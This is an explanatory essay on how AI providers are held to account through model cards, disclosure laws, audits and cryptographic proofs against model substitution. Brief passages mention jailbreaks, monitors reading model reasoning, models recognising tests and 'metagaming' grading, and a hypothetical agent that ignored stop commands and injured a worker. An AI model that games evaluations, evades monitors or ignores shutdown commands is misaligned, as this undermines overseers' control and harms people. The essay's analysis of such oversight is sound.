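# Model cards, audits, disclosure laws and cryptographic proofs as means of holding AI systems to account

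## What it takes to hold a deployed AI system to account

Companies use AI systems to score loan applications, decide insurance claims and answer questions from the public. They also claim that a system is accurate, that it treats groups alike, or that a certain model wrote a certain answer. Outsiders can seldom check these claims, because the provider (the company that runs an AI system and makes claims about it) usually keeps the model secret. Four instruments address this problem. Providers write documents about their own systems, laws require them to disclose some facts, and outside auditors examine the systems. The fourth instrument, verifiable computation, uses cryptography and special features of computer chips to let someone check that a machine carried out a stated computation correctly, without repeating it. Documents, laws and audits are familiar from other industries. Verifiable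 computation is newer, and how much it adds depends on what accountability requires.

### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a professor of public administration, thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a way to establish whether European Union officials were accountable.

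The definition deliberately excludes explanations addressed to nobody in particular and monologues that no one can interrupt. The duty can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. Scholars disagree about whether consequences are necessary. Some think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of a penalty, even if it is never imposed, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still secure redress, and because forums often approve of the conduct they examine and may even reward it. The consequences can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

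Transparency is weaker than accountability because it provides information without ensuring that there is a forum to examine it. A bank that posts four hundred pages of test results on its website is transparent, but it has not yet accounted for anything if nobody in particular has the job of reading them, the standing to question the bank and some means of penalizing it for a falsehood.

No one can fine a piece of software or ask it to justify itself, so the actor is always the provider, and "holding an AI system to account" means holding its provider to account for what the system does. Accountability mostly happens after the event, a view that later scholarship such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps. By then the provider may have changed the model several times, so the forum needs evidence from the time of the decision.

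### Two claims and five questions

A company can make claims about how its model performs or about which model it is running. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a secret model might say that the model is 95% accurate and that its approval rates for two groups of applicants differ by at most 3 percentage points. A company that sells answers from a language model might say that every answer comes from a specific, named model whose test results it has published.

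A forum first has to ask *what is claimed*, because the bank's claim is not specific enough to check. Accuracy presumably means predicting who will repay, but the bank doesn't specify over what period or for which applicants. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figure may cover only those it approved. The 3-point figure also needs a sample size. With 1,000 applicants in each group and approval rates near 60%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way, which is larger than the gap the bank is promising.

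Suppose the bank answers all that and names its test. It might still have dropped awkward cases from the data, run twenty tests and reported the best, or invented the number. Hence a further question: *was it measured as stated?*

An honest measurement applies only to the model that the bank measured. Banks retrain their models, and a provider under pressure to cut costs may prefer to run a cheaper model than the one it tested, so a forum must also ask *whether the measured model is the one in use*. For the company that sells answers, this is almost the only question. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that customers who reach a model only through the provider's interface cannot verify which version they are getting, and that a drop in quality may be hard to spot by hand. Serving a different or cheaper model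 than the one named or tested is called model substitution.

Now suppose that every figure is true, the right model is running, and 95% of all applicants would repay. A model that approves everybody is then 95% accurate and has equal approval rates for the two groups, so both of the bank's figures would hold for a model that does no screening. Equal approval rates can also hide that a bank picks good risks in one group and almost at random in the other. *Does the measure answer the concern?* is therefore a separate question, and the one people most easily forget once they have a number in front of them.

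The remaining question, from Bovens, is who can act if the claim is false. An applicant who can show that the bank misreported its figures, but has no court, regulator or newspaper to take the evidence to, cannot hold the bank to account.

### The four instruments

A model card is a provider's own document describing a model's uses, tests and limits. A system card covers the same things for a model together with its safeguards. Both give the provider's claims, sometimes in great detail, but readers have to rely on the provider's word that those claims are true.

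A disclosure law requires a provider to publish or report specified facts about its AI systems. In many cases it also names the body the provider must answer to, and it can penalize a provider for failing to report or for reporting falsely. Someone still has to check whether the reported facts are true.

In a third-party audit, people outside the provider assess its system or conduct against stated criteria. They can repeat the provider's measurements or argue that it measured the wrong thing. They depend on the access they get, and they see the system only as it stood during the audit.

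Verifiable computation takes two main forms. In the first, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the second, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement of what software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) rates the proofs as mathematically stronger but notes that the time and memory they take still depend heavily on the model's design and input length. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a division of labour typical of current proposals, in which the provider proves that an approved model produced a given output from approved input, and auditors then judge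 that evidence against the regulations.

### Fingerprints, envelopes and proofs

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. For most purposes the weights are the model, and the bank wants to keep them secret. *Inference* is running the trained model on an input, such as an application, to get an output, such as a decision.

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits whether the file holds a single word or the weights of a large language model. Changing one weight produces an unrecognizably different string. Some different files must have the same SHA-256 hash, since there are more possible files than strings, but nobody knows how to find two that do.

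A hash therefore serves as a fingerprint, but it can fail to hide what was hashed. If the bank published the hash of a decision, anyone could hash the words "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matched. A *commitment* prevents this by mixing in a long random string. To commit to the weights W, the bank picks a random string r, computes c = Commit(W; r), for instance by hashing the two together, and publishes c. The commitment is *hiding*, meaning that c reveals nothing about W, and *binding*, meaning that the bank cannot later produce different weights W′ and a string r′ that give the same c. To open the commitment, the bank reveals W and r, and anyone can recompute c and check that it matches.

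*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, likens a cryptographic commitment to a document in a sealed envelope held by a third party. The commitment, however, doesn't need to be guarded. An agency could print it in a newspaper, which would also give it a reliable date.

A *digital signature* ties a message to a signer. The signer signs messages with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Under the usual standard of security, someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot forge a signature on a new one. If an auditor signs the bank's commitment, customers can check that the auditor vouched for that exact commitment, but they can't tell from a signature whether the signed statement is true.

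With a commitment in place, the bank can prove something about weights that it never shows. Let x be an application, y the decision, and f the procedure that applies the weights to the application. The applicant knows c, x and y. The bank proves that it knows some W and r for which

Commit(W; r) = c and f(W, x) = y.

The bank must prove that the model it committed to, run on this application, gives this decision. A proof system for such statements needs *completeness*, so that an honest bank can always convince an honest checker, and it must be *zero-knowledge*, so that the applicant learns nothing further about the weights. Most importantly, it needs *soundness*, which means that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. Designers often aim for about one in 2¹²⁸.

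The word "knows" in the bank's statement matters because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would be worthless. Countless files share any given hash, so some weights almost certainly fit c and yield whatever decision one likes. Balan and colleagues give a parallel from SHA-256. Two 257-bit inputs must share a hash because there are more inputs than hashes, but this proof does not show that anyone can name such a pair. The bank's proof must therefore guarantee that the bank actually holds the weights, a stronger requirement that cryptographers call knowledge soundness.

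### January's commitment and June's model

In January the bank trains a model with weights W₁. An auditor measures the model and confirms both of the bank's figures. The bank publishes a commitment c₁ to these weights. The auditor checks that c₁ commits to the model it measured, then signs c₁ together with the results. In June the bank replaces the model with another, W₂, without disclosing the change. W₂ refuses more applicants from one of the two groups.

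If the bank has only published c₁, nothing happens, because that commitment has no connection to the machine that processes applications. The auditor's signature is still valid, and W₁ is still stored on a disk at the bank. If a court orders the bank to open the commitment, the bank can do so truthfully, and the court will find January's model.

Checking each decision against c₁ provides the connection. Suppose that in June W₂ refuses an applicant whom W₁ would have approved. The bank has to prove to her that the model in c₁ gives "refuse" on her application, which is false. Binding prevents the bank from opening c₁ to W₂, and soundness prevents it from passing off the false statement as true. If the bank withholds the proof, or publishes a new commitment, c₂, which lacks the auditor's signature, she can see that something has changed. Otherwise it has to give her the decision that W₁ gives.

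The check reveals a swapped model only when the swap changes a decision. If the two models agree on an applicant, the bank can run W₁ separately and give her a valid proof. The applicant also has to make sure that the proof uses her real application, including her real income, and that her c₁ is the same as everyone else's. A bank that used a different commitment for each group could prove every decision correctly and still apply different rules to each group.

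Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the same arrangement for an insurer, which commits to an audited model and then proves that each claim decision came from that model. They also warn that a model can pass an audit on data the provider knew beforehand and still do badly on new cases. The proofs would then be valid, but they would show only that the same bad model decided every customer's claim.

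The bank could also make the connection without proving every decision. It could commit to each application and decision as it goes along, and a court could later order it to open the commitments and rerun a sample. This works only if a rerun gives the same result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the company that sells answers could blame any mismatch on chance. For randomized programs in general, Kroll and colleagues propose drawing one short random number, the seed, recording it, and computing all later "random" choices from it. Anyone with the seed can then replay the run. The provider must not be able to choose the seed, because it could try thousands and keep the one that gave the outcome it wanted.

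### Where the idea came from

The idea of committing to a rule and then proving that each decision followed it goes back to Joshua Kroll's doctoral work at Princeton. A summary of that work, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, presents the protocol as a way to produce evidence for political, legal or social oversight, even when part of the decision policy stays secret. The 2017 article brought the idea to lawyers and challenged a common view in legal scholarship that the way to make software accountable is to publish its source code.

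The article raises several objections to publishing code as a remedy. Most people cannot read code, and experts often misjudge what it will do. In machine learning, the code shows only how the system learned, while the rule it applies is in the weights. Publication may also expose trade secrets or help tax cheats. And a person who has read the published rule can still wonder whether it was applied to her. This last objection seems the strongest, since better documentation would not answer it.

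Kroll and colleagues propose guaranteeing "procedural regularity" instead of requiring full disclosure. Under procedural regularity, the decision-maker uses the same rule in every case and fixes it before knowing whom it will affect. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision, and no interested party controls any random element. The decision-maker publishes cryptographic commitments to the rule, the input and the decision, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule, applied to the input, yields the decision. In a dispute, a court can order the decision-maker to open the commitments.

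The article's worked example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Programming errors and lax management spoiled the results first announced for the 2012 lottery, and some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends, a suspicion that can put winners in danger at home. Publishing the program would not let outsiders repeat the draw, because it took random numbers from the computer's operating system, and publishing the entries would expose the applicants. Under the proposal, the department would commit to its software well in advance, commit to the applications, let outsiders contribute to the random seed, and prove that these produce the announced winners. The article acknowledges that it is harder to prove that the department has not added entries for people who never applied.

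The article also describes a precedent for the bank's swapped model. Many American jurisdictions require certification of voting software before officials may use it, but in many cases officials have run updated, uncertified versions, often to fix bugs or add functions. Even if nobody meant any harm, the certificate did not cover the software in use.

Other researchers applied the same pattern to secret government processes. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes audits that the public can check even when both the records and the rules governing them are secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance actions and prove that their conduct is consistent.

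A workshop that Kroll attended in San Francisco in April 2019 led to a much broader treatment, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). It examines how AI developers could move from ethical principles to *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. This sense of "verify" is looser than a cryptographer's. A good audit verifies a claim if it makes the claim much more probable, while a zero-knowledge proof must exclude error almost entirely, though only for the exact statement it covers. The report's ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. They include third-party auditing, logs of how a system was built and run, and secure chips for machine learning, but not zero-knowledge proofs. The report does discuss model substitution in a passage on cloud computing, which suggests that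 hardware could assure customers that an AI service is not running a weaker model than it advertises.

Brundage and colleagues note that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies must still align developers' incentives with the public interest. Kroll and colleagues point out that a cryptographic commitment does not prevent its maker from committing to meaningless data or deliberately losing the key. When the commitment has to be opened, the misconduct is clear, but not what it was, so an authority has to punish the refusal to open it and assume the worst about the contents. A proof made at the time of the decision closes that gap, because nobody can prove anything about a commitment to meaningless data.

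Procedural regularity means that a decision-maker applied its rule consistently, but a consistently applied rule can still be foolish or illegal. Some substantive properties can also be proved. For example, the bank could show that a given applicant's score would have been the same had she been a man. But a model that never looks at sex can still discriminate, for instance if it was trained on the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers. To prove that a system is fair, someone must first define fairness in terms a computer can evaluate, and Kroll and colleagues tell computer scientists not to expect such a definition from the policy process. Legislators often leave their terms vague, sometimes because they cannot agree and sometimes because they do not know what cases will arise, and courts fill in the meaning one dispute at a time. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise engineers to build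 systems that a court can review afterwards, and they leave the judgement of fairness to that review.

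## Model cards and system cards

A court or regulator that reviews an AI system after the event needs a record of what the provider said the system would do. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed the best-known kind, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They pointed out that makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how each part performs under different test conditions, while trained models came with little comparable documentation. Users had to find the faults themselves. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face, and later showed with collaborators that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

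### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to be one or two pages long. The right-hand column shows how the bank with the secret loan model might fill one in.

| Section | What the developer enters | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact address | Version 4, January, decision trees |
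| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Personal loans; not mortgages or business loans |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Sex, age and ethnicity may matter; tested sex and age only |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, margins of error | Share of borrowers classified correctly, with 95% confidence intervals |
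| Evaluation data | Test data, reasons for choosing it, any filtering | 20,000 past loans, without incomplete files |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Older loans, with shares by sex and age |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Accuracy and approval rates by sex, by age, and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on people's lives, risks and remedies | A wrongful refusal may push people into costlier credit |
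| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, further tests needed | No repayment data on refused applicants |

In the Factors section, the developer must list the factors that could plausibly matter, then the ones it tested, and explain any difference. One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. It lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but Mitchell and colleagues tested only gender and age, because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the rest. They found that the model was especially prone to label older men as smiling when they were not. A buyer can quickly see from the card both this fault and which of the listed factors were not tested.

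Mitchell and colleagues ask for model cards to report results for combinations of factors, because results for single factors can conceal a gap. They cite Emma DeGraffenreid's failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in factory jobs, but those women were white and those Black workers were men. A bank's approval rates could mislead in the same way. Suppose its applicants divide equally among men and women from two ethnic groups, X and Y. Its model approves 70% of the men from X and the women from Y, but only 50% of the women from X and the men from Y. The approval rate is then 60% for men, for women, for X and for Y, so a card that reported each factor separately would show no gap.

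The format gives developers a lot of room to protect trade secrets. They need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and if they cannot describe their training data in full, Mitchell and colleagues ask only for basic details such as the mix of groups in it. In the second sample card, for a model that scores online comments for toxicity, the training data is proprietary.

### From models to systems

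A chatbot combines a model with filters, tools, standing instructions and monitoring, and a fault in any of these can hurt somebody. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. It credits Meta with formalizing the system card, which documents the whole system. Meta has published 22 system cards for general readers, covering systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram.

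OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card" for a longer and more technical document, published with a new model and largely about its dangers and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, illustrates why the system is the right thing to document. The two are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A description of the weights alone would be identical for both products, even though customers can do different things with them.

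### Checking a card from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, runs to about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' website *Model Cards*. OpenAI reports how the model handles harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards), how it answers health questions, and whether it respects restrictions and warnings. Pages 43 to 70 cover monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning. The chapter on data and training is much shorter, starting on page 6 and ending by page 7. Anthropic has also disclosed little about training. *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's June models as undisclosed.

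A reader who has only the document can check whether OpenAI dropped a test that it used for an earlier model, and whether the text agrees with the charts. She can also ask the two outside testers OpenAI names, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, whether the card reports their findings fairly. OpenAI admits that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, limits what Astra's alignment results can show. Companies have little reason to invent bad news about their own products, so these admissions deserve more confidence than the flattering statements. However, a reader cannot tell from them what other bad news OpenAI may have left out.

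Anyone with an account can test other results. OpenAI has published the questions and grading criteria of HealthBench, its test of health advice, so an outsider can rerun it. She could also imitate the "Broken Search Tool" test by giving the model a search tool that fails and checking whether it reports the failure. If her results differ from OpenAI's, though, she will not know whether the cause is her prompts, the settings or a change in the model since September.

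Readers have to take some claims in a system card on trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, which came from real use and from people OpenAI had asked to attack the model. To check this, an outsider would need the requests, the rules for choosing them, the grades and both models, but OpenAI can hardly publish its users' conversations. The card also covers a forecast of misbehaviour based on traffic from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and a study of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how one will be graded) during training. Outsiders could not repeat either of these, even with unlimited access to the finished model.

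Tests drawn from real use probably predict a model's behaviour best, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check because the data is private. Anyone can rerun a public test, though its questions may be in the model's training data.

### What developers put in and leave out

Most model cards come from much smaller developers, who post them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards for a 2024 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. A typical reader could therefore learn how a model was made more easily than when it would fail. By mid-2025 the platform had grown to more than 1.7 million models, and over half of the repositories had incomplete documentation, according to Sidhpurwala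 and colleagues.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared model cards with ethical guidelines. They extracted 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of cards and ten model cards, then looked for each requirement in each source. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, the training process or the results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. The cards rarely included measures for security and privacy, which the guidelines stress, and developers also tended to neglect explainability, user autonomy and fairness.

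Ten cards is a small sample. Ordinary cards are probably worse, because five of the ten came from a pool that earlier studies had praised. But a list that merges the requirements of 26 guidelines is a harsh standard for a two-page document, and some omissions may be sensible. For example, a model that converts text into numbers for a search engine does not obviously need a passage on user autonomy.

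The best evidence on large companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general model on which others build products.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers everything that companies disclose, including cards. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six with help from an AI agent, whose findings they reviewed by hand. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, and the resulting changes raised the average by almost 10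 points.

The 13 companies' final scores averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Twelve of the companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell how much of a score comes from memorised answers. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although Wan and colleagues note that many of these companies publish a model card or technical report.

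IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, though openness was easier for IBM than for some of the others. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. A company has more to lose by being open if it faces copyright suits over its training data or regards its computing power as its main advantage.

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported the latest result under the title *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, while acknowledging that the criteria had changed. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it optimized for. Participation also fell, from 14 company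 reports to seven. In 2024, companies had used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Mistral, which lost 37 points, did not submit a report in 2025. Some of the decline is real, as AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 and then stopped, but nobody knows how much of the drop would remain under the 2024 criteria.

### How cards answer the five questions

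Cards are most useful for stating what is claimed about a model. The smile detector's card includes a warning that the model is not suitable for detecting emotions. Such a warning takes minutes to write and needs no cryptography. For a small model, the whole card takes little work because the developer already has the results.

Providers can also be vague when they disclose in prose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the Index's assessment of Claude 4, gave Anthropic 3 points out of 20 for disclosures about training data. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it cleaned and filtered data using several methods, "including deduplication and classification". It received no point for this, partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

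Software also can't easily compare one company's prose with another's. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found no common structure among the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google publish. They propose giving every safety hazard an identifier, like the CVE numbers that engineers use for software flaws, so that a customer's software could look up which hazards a provider has fixed. Until something like this exists, people have to read the documents themselves, as the makers of the Free Systems trading cards did to cover 28 models from nine companies.

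A card offers only the provider's word that a claim *was measured as stated*. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that its usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading results. A provider can also mislead readers with a genuine test result. Suppose the bank's model is right about 93% of borrowers. On a random sample of 1,000 loans, the measured accuracy will typically miss the true figure by about 0.8 percentage points. If the bank tests twenty such samples and reports only the best result, the reported figure will average about 94.5%.

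Test settings leave developers similar discretion. In the table of scores that accompanies Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, is labelled "High effort", while the older models' scores have no such label. The label is better than nothing, but readers have to look up the method in the system card, and most people who see the number will not.

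A card names a version of the model but does not show whether the model that was measured is the one in use. It also goes out of date quickly. Mitchell and colleagues' toxicity card compares the first and fifth versions of the same product. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a customer with the old card would have misjudged the new model. OpenAI published its Astra card on 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with results for two updated models, on 7 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

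Companies can revise a card after publishing it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later. According to the change log, the company corrected the model's name on several figures and the effort setting at which Fable had done best on one test. It also noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. Keeping a public log is good practice because a court can use it to establish what the company was claiming on a given day. All 13 companies in the Index publish change logs for their models, but six disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a customer may struggle to match an entry to the model she is using.

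Whether *the measure answers the concern* depends on whose concern it is. The provider decides which risks to test and often what level of risk is acceptable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. These ratings are more credible because they are not reassuring, but OpenAI set the scale itself. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants to know whether the model erred in her case, but the card can show at most how often it errs for women her age.

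The last question is *who can act if the claim is false*. A card has no forum of its own, in Bovens's sense, although some laws now oblige providers to publish similar documents and answer for them. There are informal critics, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the major system cards as they appear. He gave one part of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". He cannot compel Anthropic to reply, but he has a specific published passage to criticise. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model would use its card to seek remedies, and a dated public statement does make it harder for a provider to say later that it had promised nothing. Providers seem to understand this. In his review of OpenAI's November card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a lot of the material has to be there "in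 case something goes wrong".

As long as cards are voluntary, providers that expect a court to hold them to every sentence have a reason to write less. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published capability tests with their models, but only four published tests of the risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores help sell the product, while a reported risk could help an injured customer sue.

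## Laws that require AI companies to disclose

A company that publishes a model card voluntarily can leave out any risk it chooses. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that limit this choice for developers of the largest models. The European Union gained the power to enforce a broader law in August 2026. These laws require companies to publish some facts, send others to a government office and keep certain documents on file. They differ most in what officials can do once they have the documents.

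### What companies must publish, report and keep

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law usually known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take almost four months to do that many. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

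Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights.

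Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results in the report. A system card that contains this information counts as the report. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

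New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53 word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate bill S. 8828 (2026), also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly audits, as well as machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims".

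The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the regulator, inform businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

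A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, redacting only what national security law requires. They also commit to describing how they intend the model to behave, as Alan Chan notes in a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI. Much of this material never reaches the public, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish their framework and transparency report on their websites.

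| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
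| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Kept on file | Unredacted originals, 5 years | Same | Same | Technical documentation, 10 years under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

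### When a card becomes a legal statement

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish a transparency report, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework. The law also makes the framework binding. If a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the company releases a model without that test, the attorney general can now sue the company for breaking its promise.

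SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable mistake in a system card is not a violation. The ban also covers little beyond catastrophic risk. If a company inflates its model's score on a coding test or secretly serves a cheaper model, SB 53 doesn't help the customer, though ordinary consumer-protection law might. Frontier developers with revenues below $500 million must publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the clause on civil penalties applies only to large developers.

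A company can still protect itself by being vague, because the law mostly requires summaries. A statement such as "We consider a range of biological risks" is hard to prove false.

### From an incident to a penalty

Suppose the company that sells answers is a large developer with $2 billion in revenue. On Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers learn that a customer's agent running on its model ignored commands to stop and injured a warehouse worker. All three states treat loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" if it causes bodily injury. New York and Illinois give the company 72 hours to report the incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so those reports are due on Thursday. California's report is due by 16 March. If there were still an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell the police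 or another suitable authority.

The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. In California and New York, it must also state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A single paragraph would meet these requirements. None of the three laws requires the company to attach logs, identify the exact version of the model or supply a fingerprint of its weights.

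California's Office of Emergency Services must then review the report. It may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs, question engineers or run the model. The attorney general has investigative powers under other laws and could obtain documents in a lawsuit, but would need a reason to start investigating.

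New York's office may be able to go further and require the logs, because it can write regulations that add reporting duties and the RAISE Act specifically mentions information from after an incident. The office's parent department also supervises banks and is used to asking companies for records. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue.

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers. If the AI Act applies to the incident, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's access to the European market.

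If the company reports on time and has followed its framework, it owes no penalty under SB 53, even though somebody was hurt. If it hides the incident, California can fine it at most $1 million for that violation, or 0.05% of its revenue. In the EU, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $60 million. The injured worker can sue under ordinary law, but she cannot get the incident report through a public records request, because all three states exempt it. The public will receive only anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies are large enough to be covered, officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without identifying the company.

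The office would never learn of many serious events. If spies steal a frontier model's weights, the company must report the theft in the three states only if it leads to death or bodily injury. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that includes damage to property, so an employee could report a theft that the company has no duty to disclose. Under the EU code, signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

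### The investigations of 2026

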